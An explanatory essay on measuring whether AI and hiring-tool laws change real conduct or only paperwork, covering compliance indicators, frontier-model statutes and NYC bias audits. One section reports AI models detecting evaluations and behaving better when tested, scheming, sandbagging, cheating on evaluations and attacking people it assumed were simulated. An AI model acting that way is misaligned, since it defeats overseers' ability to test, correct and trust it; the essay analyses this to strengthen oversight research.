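# Measuring whether AI regulation changes what developers do or only what they document

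## Paper compliance, substantive compliance and the laws in question

Most of the duties that governments have so far placed on companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) require them to produce a document that others can read, such as a notice, a risk assessment, an audit report or a published safety plan. A company can produce all of these without changing how it builds and sells its products. Researchers encountered the problem of telling from outside whether a company had changed its practices in employment law, auditing and data protection, well before any legislature passed a law on AI.

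Website consent banners are a simple example of the difference between paper and substantive compliance. European law requires a website to get a visitor's consent before it stores advertising cookies, small files that let advertisers recognise a browser across different sites. Suppose two websites show a banner with a "reject" button, but only one blocks the advertising cookies when a visitor clicks it. The other closes the banner and stores them anyway, a fault that researchers have found on real sites. The two look the same in a screenshot, so to tell them apart, an inspector has to click the button and record what the browser receives.

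The site that tracks its visitors regardless shows *paper compliance*, which means producing the documents, notices or procedures a law requires without changing the conduct it targets. The site that stops tracking them shows *substantive compliance*, which means changing that conduct, whether or not the change is well documented. A small shop that removes every tracker from its website but never writes a privacy policy has complied in substance.

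Paper compliance is sometimes illegal, as with the dead button, and sometimes lawful. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly *bias audit* of software that scores or screens job applicants. The audit is an independent calculation of how the tool's results differ by sex and race. Its main figure is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 20% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.5. An employer may publish that figure and keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), told employers that the law requires no specific action in response to audit results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Researchers who counted violations of Local Law 144 would therefore find none at this employer, even though its hiring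 had become no fairer.

Deciding what conduct a law aims at also takes some judgement. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA, opens with findings in which the state's legislature declares that it means to create more transparency and adds that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. On a narrow reading, the law aims only at publication, so a company that publishes has done what the legislature wanted. The legislature can also be read as hoping for more careful development. Both readings are defensible, but only the wider one gives a researcher a reason to examine more than what the company publishes.

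### From legal duty to outcome

Regulation can be viewed as a chain of four parts. A legal duty leads a company to write a document, the document changes how its staff work (internal practice), and that change leads to a better result for the people the law protects (the outcome). For example, a law might require a company to publish a plan for managing dangerous capabilities in AI models. The plan is the document. The practice is the testing staff do before a release and the decision to hold a model back if the tests go badly. The outcome is that fewer people get useful help from the model in, say, making a weapon.

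A company with a legal duty to document may produce nothing, perhaps because it has concluded that the law does not cover it. Companies often decide this themselves. Local Law 144 applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and an employer knows far better than any outsider how much weight its recruiters give to a score. California's legislators anticipated the same difficulty. They required the state's Department of Technology to review the California law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

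A document fails to govern practice when staff ignore it or have never heard of it, or when its wording is so loose that any practice fits. California, New York and Illinois have tried to prevent this by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a *safety framework*, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. A developer that fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty. However, the developer chooses most of the commitments in the framework and may rewrite it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, since under this rule a developer that promises a great deal risks a penalty for missing a single test, even if it does more than one that keeps a few modest promises.

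Even honest practice may not produce the intended outcome. A test can miss the capability it was designed to find, or a company can move the risky activity to a product outside the law's scope. Outcomes also improve for reasons unrelated to the law, such as pressure from customers. For the laws on advanced models, the outcome is close to unobservable. All three states define a catastrophic risk by a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody can judge such a law by counting incidents year to year, so most of the evidence has to come from internal practice, the part of the chain that outsiders see least.

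Finally, conduct can change without producing any document. An employer may drop a scoring tool to avoid the cost of an audit. Its careers page then has no audit report, just like the page of an employer that has ignored the law.

### The dispute over whether documents change conduct

Sociologists described the gap between document and practice almost fifty years ago. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, plans and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. The procedures often fit the daily work badly, so managers keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and avoid inspecting the work too closely. For example, hospitals track the patients they treat and schools track the students they graduate, but they pay less attention to who got well or learned anything.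 Meyer and Rowan did not see this as fraud, because the people involved mostly act in good faith and trust that their colleagues do too.

Lauren Edelman (1992) brought the idea to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, a study of how American employers responded to civil rights legislation. The statutes banned discrimination but did not specify what employers had to do to comply, and enforcement was weak. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules, which showed attention to the law whether or not hiring and promotion changed. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that judges had come to accept the mere presence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, so the companies' own notion of compliance became part of the law. In two 1998 decisions, for instance, the US Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment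 claims partly by showing that they had taken reasonable care, and a written policy with a complaints procedure is strong evidence of such care.

Something similar could happen with AI. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act (European Commission consolidated text), providers may rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard replaces them. Companies helped draft the existing code. The parallel is imperfect because EU officials oversaw that drafting, whereas American employers designed their equal-opportunity offices largely on their own.

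Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a related argument about inspection in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, and Power observed that auditors often examined an organisation's systems of control rather than the underlying work, because the systems were easier to check. Organisations then rearranged themselves to be auditable. Power called the result a ritual of verification that reassured people without telling them much.

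Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan were more hopeful. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) they interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. American privacy statutes looked patchy and weak on paper, yet these officers had staff, budgets and a say in company strategy. The officers attributed this largely to the Federal Trade Commission's open-ended power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, which made it risky to do only the minimum, and to state laws that forced companies to tell customers about data breaches. Bamberger and Mulligan's book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) compared five countries and found that privacy officers were most influential in the United States and Germany.

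Their work suggests how writing a document can change what a company does. Whoever writes it needs answers from engineers, which means meetings, a budget and eventually a department. Once the company has published a promise, breaking it carries legal risk. The state laws on advanced AI models rely on the same mechanism by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its own framework.

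Ari Waldman's *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) reported on interviews with engineers, designers and lawyers at technology companies, and found that privacy officers' ambitious ideas had seldom reached the people who designed the software. Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) applied Edelman's argument to data protection, concluding that training sessions, impact assessments and purchased compliance software had become checklists that stood in for privacy itself.

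The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed well-regarded heads of privacy offices, which probably makes their account more favourable. Waldman interviewed people further down the organization, and a company can have a powerful privacy office and a product team that rarely hears from it. Both accounts also rely on interviews, so neither shows how the companies' products handled personal data before and after a privacy office was set up. They disagree about whether what is documented carries over into practice, and settling that takes evidence about products and decisions.

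### The laws

**The GDPR.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 25 May 2018 to organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU, including many based elsewhere. They need a legal ground, such as consent, for handling the data. They must also keep records of what they do with it, assess risky uses in advance and, in many cases, appoint a data protection officer. The cookie rule comes from an older law, the ePrivacy Directive, but the GDPR determines what counts as valid consent.

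New York City's **Local Law 144** took effect on 1 January 2023, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July. Employers and employment agencies may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The employer is responsible for meeting these requirements even if a vendor built the tool and arranged the audit.

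The EU AI Act's duties for providers of *general-purpose AI models*, meaning models such as large language models that can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about their models to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

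An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It did not change those dates, but it moved the start of the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products, according to another firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). The duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for older ones. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the European Commission described "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice, with formal powers in reserve.

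**California's SB 53** took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first of three similar state laws on *frontier developers*, which all three define as developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Penalties reach $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026).

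SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists requirements that legislators left out of the new bill, including a capability to shut models down completely, safeguards in place before training began, and yearly independent audits. Those requirements mostly governed conduct, while the remaining ones rely heavily on disclosure. They also build on what companies were already doing, as California's legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, though not all of them reported enough or consistently. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the company published it because of the law.

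New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the original bill's proposed ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes "in detail" how they handle catastrophic risk, and frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

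Governor JB Pritzker signed **Illinois's SB 315**, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) described it as the first state AI law to require independent audits. Developers must report on new models, and report incidents within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027. They don't have to publish and follow a framework, or undergo the yearly audit, until 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must report both on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has substantially complied. An auditor who checks only the controls will repeat the pattern that Power described in Britain. The access is wide enough for the auditor to also compare the company's test records with the models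 it released.

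## Turning a legal duty into conduct that can be measured

An auditor in Illinois who compares a developer's test records with the models it released must first decide what in those records would be evidence of careful testing, which might include the date on a test log. An observable fact used to judge whether conduct has changed is called an *indicator*. Researchers do best to choose indicators before they look at any company, because almost every company can point to something it does well.

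The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) worked on the same problem for treaties, which are worded more vaguely than most statutes. Its *Report on Indicators for Monitoring Compliance with International Human Rights Instruments* (2006) proposed breaking each right into a few attributes that cover the legal text without overlapping. For the right to food, these were nutrition, food safety and consumer protection, availability, and accessibility. Each attribute then has three kinds of indicator. Structural indicators record what a state has accepted on paper, such as a ratified treaty; process indicators record what the state does; and outcome indicators record how people fare. OHCHR noted that outcomes change slowly and have many causes. Life expectancy, for example, depends on immunisation, education and food supply. Process indicators therefore show a government's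 efforts sooner.

The same scheme works for companies if the published document replaces the ratified treaty. AI laws need an extra step because many of them require a document and only imply what the developer should do. An evaluator therefore quotes the duty, states the harm that legislators wanted to reduce, and names the conduct that would reduce it, before listing indicators for the document, the practice and the outcome.

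### A worked example: assessing catastrophic risk before a release

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer's safety framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities and "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". The summary of risk assessments that accompanies each new model must cover the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

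The exact wording matters because the statute sets no threshold of its own and does not forbid releasing a model that crosses one. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* concluded that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". That slightly understates the law, which also requires a developer to follow its framework.

SB 53 lists three routes to a catastrophe: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes its developer's or user's control. Each needs its own test. For weapons, the statute excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, so testing whether a model can recite textbook chemistry would not measure the help the statute covers. A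 better test compares how far people get using the model with how far similar people get using a search engine.

A developer that follows the practice decides before release what level of capability would be dangerous, and tests the model about as hard as a determined user would. If the result is bad, the developer adds safeguards and tests again, or holds the model back. A developer that has already fixed the launch date and would launch whatever the tests found has done an assessment but isn't following the practice.

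**The indicators.** The table gives some candidates for the weapons route.

| | Indicator | Who produces the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The framework states a threshold precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether a model has crossed it | The developer |
| Document | The release report summarises the tests and their results | The developer |
| Practice | Test logs show that staff tested the version that went on sale, and finished before managers approved the release | The developer, in records it made for its own use |
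| Practice | After a bad result, managers delayed, restricted or cancelled a release | Internal records, staff, outside evaluators |
| Outcome | Outside experts fail to get more weapons help from the released model than from a search engine | Outside testers |
| Outcome | Investigators find few cases of people using the model in attempts to make weapons | Police, regulators, the developer |

Some of these measures are easy to misread. A developer that has never delayed a release may ignore its tests, or it may never have had a bad result. The share of bad results that led to a change is more useful, but for one company it may rest on two or three cases. The outside experts' test is only a stand-in for the outcome, because the catastrophes SB 53 defines are too rare to measure directly.

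It helps to set a passing value for each indicator in advance, which OHCHR calls a benchmark, such as immunising 90% of one-year-olds. For AI testing, a researcher might require that tests ended at least a week before managers approved the release. Without a value set beforehand, a log that ends the evening before approval and one that ends a month before both look like evidence of testing.

### Why evidence the company did not write weighs more

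An indicator is informative if it turns up much more often among companies that have the practice than among those that lack it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

P(practice | evidence) = P(evidence | practice) × P(practice) / P(evidence)

Suppose that 100 of 200 developers properly assess catastrophic risk before release and the other 100 do not. Of the developers that do, 95 publish a document describing their assessments, and 80 of the others publish one too, because the law requires it and writing one takes little effort. Of the 175 developers with a document, 95 assess risk properly, which is 54%. A researcher who picks a developer at random and reads its document can therefore raise the probability that it assesses risk properly only from 50% to 54%.

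Now suppose that outsiders test the released models, and 90 of the careful developers pass but only 20 of the others. Of the 110 that pass, 90 have the practice, so a pass raises the probability that a developer has it from 50% to 82%. These numbers are invented, but in general the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates, which is about 1.2 for the document (95 to 80) and 4.5 for the test (90 to 20).

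A missing document is more informative than a published one. Only 5 careful developers fail to publish, against 20 of the others, so the probability that a developer is careful falls to 20% if it doesn't publish. This holds only where the law plainly covers the company. Otherwise the result is *null compliance*, where outsiders find no evidence of compliance but cannot call this a violation because they cannot tell whether the law applies.

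By the same arithmetic, a disclosure law can make each published document weaker evidence of what a company does. Suppose that before the law, when publication was voluntary, 60 of the careful developers published and 20 of the others did. A document then meant a 75% chance that the practice existed. After the law, many more developers published, and that chance fell. Penalties for false statements counteract this, but mostly for specific claims. A careless developer can safely publish a page of general commitments, but it takes a bigger risk if it writes that an outside laboratory tested the final version in March.

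Outside evidence can also be weak. If the developer picks the tester, sees the questions beforehand and decides whether to publish the result, many careless developers will pass, and the result will be no better as evidence than a document the company wrote itself. Researchers should also be wary of combining indicators as though they were independent. In the example, the 84% for a document and a passed test together assumes that the two are independent once we know whether the developer has the practice. A company that wrote its document by copying the tester's checklist would break that assumption.

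### Where the evidence can come from

The main sources differ in what they cost, who can reach them and how easily a company can distort them.

| Source | Cost | Access | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawls: software visits many websites and records what they contain | Low per site | Anyone, for public pages | Detect the crawler and show it a different page |
| Test purchases: a researcher uses the product as an ordinary customer | Moderate | Anyone the company will sell to | Difficult, unless it can identify the tester |
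| Regulator files | Low for the regulator | The regulator; others only if the law lets them in | Choose what to emphasise; outright lies carry penalties |
| Staff surveys | Moderate | Needs willing staff, and often a willing employer | Influence who answers, or make candour risky |
| Whistleblowers | Low to hear, high to verify | Only when someone comes forward | Hard to fake, but easy to deter |
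| Court discovery: parties to a lawsuit must hand over relevant records | Very high | The parties; the public if the court releases the records | Illegal to destroy records once a lawsuit is likely, but staff can learn to write less down |
| Incident records | Low once a reporting system exists | The regulator; often only totals for others | Define "incident" narrowly, or don't look for incidents |

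Crawls and test purchases show how a product behaves, and a researcher can repeat them every month across hundreds of companies. But they reveal little about why the product behaves that way. A model may refuse to discuss nerve agents because its developer spent months on the problem, or because the developer copied someone else's filter the week before launch.

The best records of a company's internal practice are usually those that people wrote before they expected an outsider to read them. Lawsuits against American tobacco companies in the 1990s uncovered millions of pages of internal papers, which showed what no survey would have revealed, that company scientists had known far more about addiction and cancer than the companies admitted. But lawsuits produce such records years late, and only from companies that are sued. Surveys are quicker, and questions about events work better than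 questions about attitudes. "Did testing on your last release finish before managers set the launch date?" is harder to answer with a slogan than "Does your company take safety seriously?"

Incident counts are easy to misread, because a developer that watches its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. A rise after a law takes effect may mean more accidents, better detection or more honest reporting. The counts also depend on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer to get round the developer's controls can count as a critical safety incident, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The counts may therefore leave out some of the most informative failures.

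California's rules also prevent researchers from seeing much of this evidence. Under SB 53, the state's public records law does not cover incident reports, employees' reports or developers' summaries of the risks from internal use. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, and the Attorney General must publish one on employees' reports. Both will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders will be able to see that incidents rose, but not whether they rose at a developer that had just changed its framework. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so a regulator or court could later compare the two versions.

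### Volkswagen and the problem of a product that detects the test

Measuring the product directly avoids most of the trouble with company documents, but it assumes that the product behaves the same way when nobody is measuring it. That assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars. American regulators approved new cars largely on laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen's software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when a car was being tested. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

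Engineers at West Virginia University found the gap between laboratory and road emissions without looking for fraud. Under a contract with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, they put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but regulators retested them and still found high emissions. After regulators refused to approve its diesels for the following year, the company admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide carried that software.

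More laboratory tests would have given the same clean result. The engineers found the discrepancy because they also measured the same cars outside the laboratory, in conditions that the software did not treat as a test.

### AI models that recognise an evaluation

Many recent AI models can also tell a test from ordinary use, and they often write that they suspect they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of episodes in one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. Chow's *Like US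 models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near American levels within months.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their detection software on purpose, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests in training without anyone at the developer intending it. Recognising tests is therefore not in itself a sign of paper compliance, but it makes conduct equally hard to measure whether or not the developer intended it.

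Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, put this difficulty into a formula. Let P_T be the rate of some behaviour in settings that look like tests, and P_D the rate in settings that look like ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

ED = P_T − P_D

In their example, a model schemes (pursues hidden aims) in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims a rate of no more than 10% in use. If other evidence shows that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, then ED is −20 points and the rate in use is 25%, so the developer's claim is false even though the model passes the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues also proved that an average score cannot reveal the differential. A model that behaves well in every test and never in use has the same average across the two settings as one that behaves well half the time in both.

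The size of the differential in practice remains unsettled, and models do not always behave better in evaluations than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for shifted its score substantially, and a false description shifted it the opposite way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with mixed results. Adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often some models acted covertly, but had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

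A newer result looks more like the Volkswagen case. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on one task, and calls it very tentative. Even so, a single benchmark score would not show how differently the two versions responded to that line.

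A researcher studying a law may see scores improve because development has become safer or because models have become better at recognising tests. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to push malicious code into a real software project during one of the UK institute's tests, and newer models behaved better when researchers replayed the scenario. Anthropic and the institute have disagreed over whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's own figures are not enough to settle such questions. Its reviewers found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that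 the company gave little indication of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

In the earlier Bayes example, passing an outside test was strong evidence of careful practice because only 20 of the 100 careless developers passed. If their models recognise the test and behave well while it runs, perhaps 60 would pass, and a pass would raise the probability of careful practice to 60% instead of 82%. If 80 passed, the probability would rise to 53%, slightly less than it did with the company's own document.

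A bad result loses much less of its value than a good one when the model thinks the situation is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

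Tests of what a model *can* do have a different weakness. A model that recognises a test for dangerous capabilities might underperform on purpose and so appear safer than it is, a risk that IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* illustrates. A model might also cheat and appear more capable than it is. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A researcher therefore has to read the transcripts as well as the scores.

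The closest equivalent to a road test is to compare a model's behaviour in evaluations with its behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, did this using the company's production data. The West Virginia engineers needed only a car and a public road, but developers hold most records of how people use AI models. Outsiders can still vary a test's wording and setting to see whether the model's behaviour changes, though they cannot be sure that the model takes any version for ordinary use. An auditor in Illinois could ask a developer for the comparison with real use.

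## Counting compliance when companies decide whether they are covered

An auditor in Illinois will know which developer to examine, but nobody outside the companies knows which employers New York City's Local Law 144 covers. Researchers can count the employers that published a bias audit but not those that should have, so they cannot calculate a compliance rate.

### How the law works

Local Law 144 places its duties on the employer that uses a hiring tool, not on the vendor that built it. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's powers, since few vendors are likely to be based in New York.

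Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses its output. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. Suppose two retailers lease the same software to decide whom to interview. One gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and experience and education 30% each. The other gives experience 40% and the score 30%. Only the first retailer needs an audit, though the same software scores applicants to both. Few recruiters are likely to work with explicit percentages, so an employer could often conclude in good faith either that its tool is covered or that it isn't.

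Industry lobbying helped narrow the definition, and Groves and colleagues found that most companies then considered their tools exempt. In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, a lawyer described several clients who put their audits aside after the final rules of April 2023 because they believed people still had enough say in their decisions.

For employers that do commission one, the audit is a short calculation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants:

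- selection rate for men = 50 / 100 = 0.5
- selection rate for women = 40 / 100 = 0.4
- impact ratio for women = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

If the tool scores people instead of accepting or rejecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. Local Law 144 does not mention this rule or set a pass mark, and it does not require employers to act on the results. The city keeps no public register of audits, so anyone who wants to read them has to search employers' websites one at a time.

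### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for the required documents in the autumn of 2023, as a job applicant might. Most of the employers on the researchers' list had recently hired Cornell graduates. The researchers added the country's top 100 internship providers and the employers they already knew had posted an audit, removed companies with no plausible link to New York, and drew 391 at random from the remaining 511. After an hour's training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked what the students had found, and Consumer Reports emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

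The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that the employer used an automated tool. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time had published 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers had published both. One of them had posted its audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

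The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Wright and colleagues listed seven possible reasons for finding none, with considerably different legal implications.

| Why a search might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
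| It uses one and has decided that the law does not apply | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but thinks publishing it too risky | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It has an audit and sends its notices by email or post | Not by doing that, but the audit summary must still be online |
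| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" summary |

Wright and colleagues introduced the term *null compliance* for situations in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law, though the employer itself may know. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and an outsider had no way to check.

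### Turning the count into a range

The 18 reports came from 4.6% of the 391 employers. To turn this into a compliance rate, let s be the share of the employers that the law covers. If every employer that published was covered, and the search missed no reports, then

compliance rate among covered employers = 4.6% / s

If the law covers a tenth of the employers, about 39 of them should have published and 18 did, so the compliance rate is about 46%. If it covers half, the rate is about 9%. The rate could be as low as 4.6%, if all 391 are covered, or as high as 100%, if only those 18 are. The search alone cannot narrow this range.

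Evidence about s is poor. Only 3 of the 26 employers that replied said the law applied to them in some way. Taking that 12% at face value gives a compliance rate of about 40%. But the denominator would then leave out employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt as well as those that really are, and such errors are much of what researchers want to detect. At the other extreme, Gerchick and colleagues cite an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, which often has automated features. That figure is far too high as an estimate of coverage, since a company can use such software without giving its score much weight.

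The numerator is uncertain too. Wright and colleagues had found 14 employers with audits in an earlier pilot. If all 14 were among the 511, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 on average. That would leave perhaps 7 new finds among 380 employers, just under 2%. Gerchick and colleagues, who searched for much longer, found audits for about the same share of the Fortune 500. But the emails turned up two reports the students had missed, from only 26 replies. At the same rate, the other 365 employers would have about 28 more, though employers with an audit to show were probably more likely to reply.

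A researcher in this position can still usefully report the raw count, along with the compliance rate under several stated assumptions about coverage. A follow-up study of employers that have already published an audit can do better, because these employers have usually accepted that the law applies to them and must renew the audit every year for as long as they use the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023 and could find a 2024 successor for 13 of them. This 52% is more informative than the 4.6% because its denominator is known, but it still doesn't measure compliance exactly. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, some of the reports came from vendors, which have no duty to renew, and the search ended in early November 2024, when some renewals may not yet have been due.

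Lawmakers could also make it easier to count the companies a law covers. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result. Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, is narrower. It covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026), so researchers there will probably face the same problem as in New York. The state laws on frontier developers should cause less trouble because they define coverage by computing power and revenue, which outsiders can at least estimate.

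### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits because one report may deal with several tools or jobs. Employers and auditors often posted the new year's report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old one. The team saved permanent copies, but one report disappeared before they saved it, so they had to leave it out. Researchers who don't start collecting reports until they need to compare them over time may find that the early ones are gone.

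Three quarters of the reports used historical data (records of real applicants). Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful audit. The team could not tell which kind the rest used. In some cases the test data had little to do with the tool. One audit used applicant scores from a random-number generator. In a large enough sample, random scores give every group roughly the same rate, so the impact ratios come out close to 1 regardless of how the real tool behaves.

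Auditors who use historical data may pool records from several employers and different jobs, which can hide discrimination within each job. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for a sales job, and the reverse for a warehouse job. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6. When the records are pooled, the tool has advanced 80 of 200 applicants from each group, and the ratio is 1. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford study which found that tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

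Using the median as the threshold is also a problem in audits of scoring tools, because employers choose their own cut-off and many will interview far fewer than half of their applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 6/14, or 0.43.

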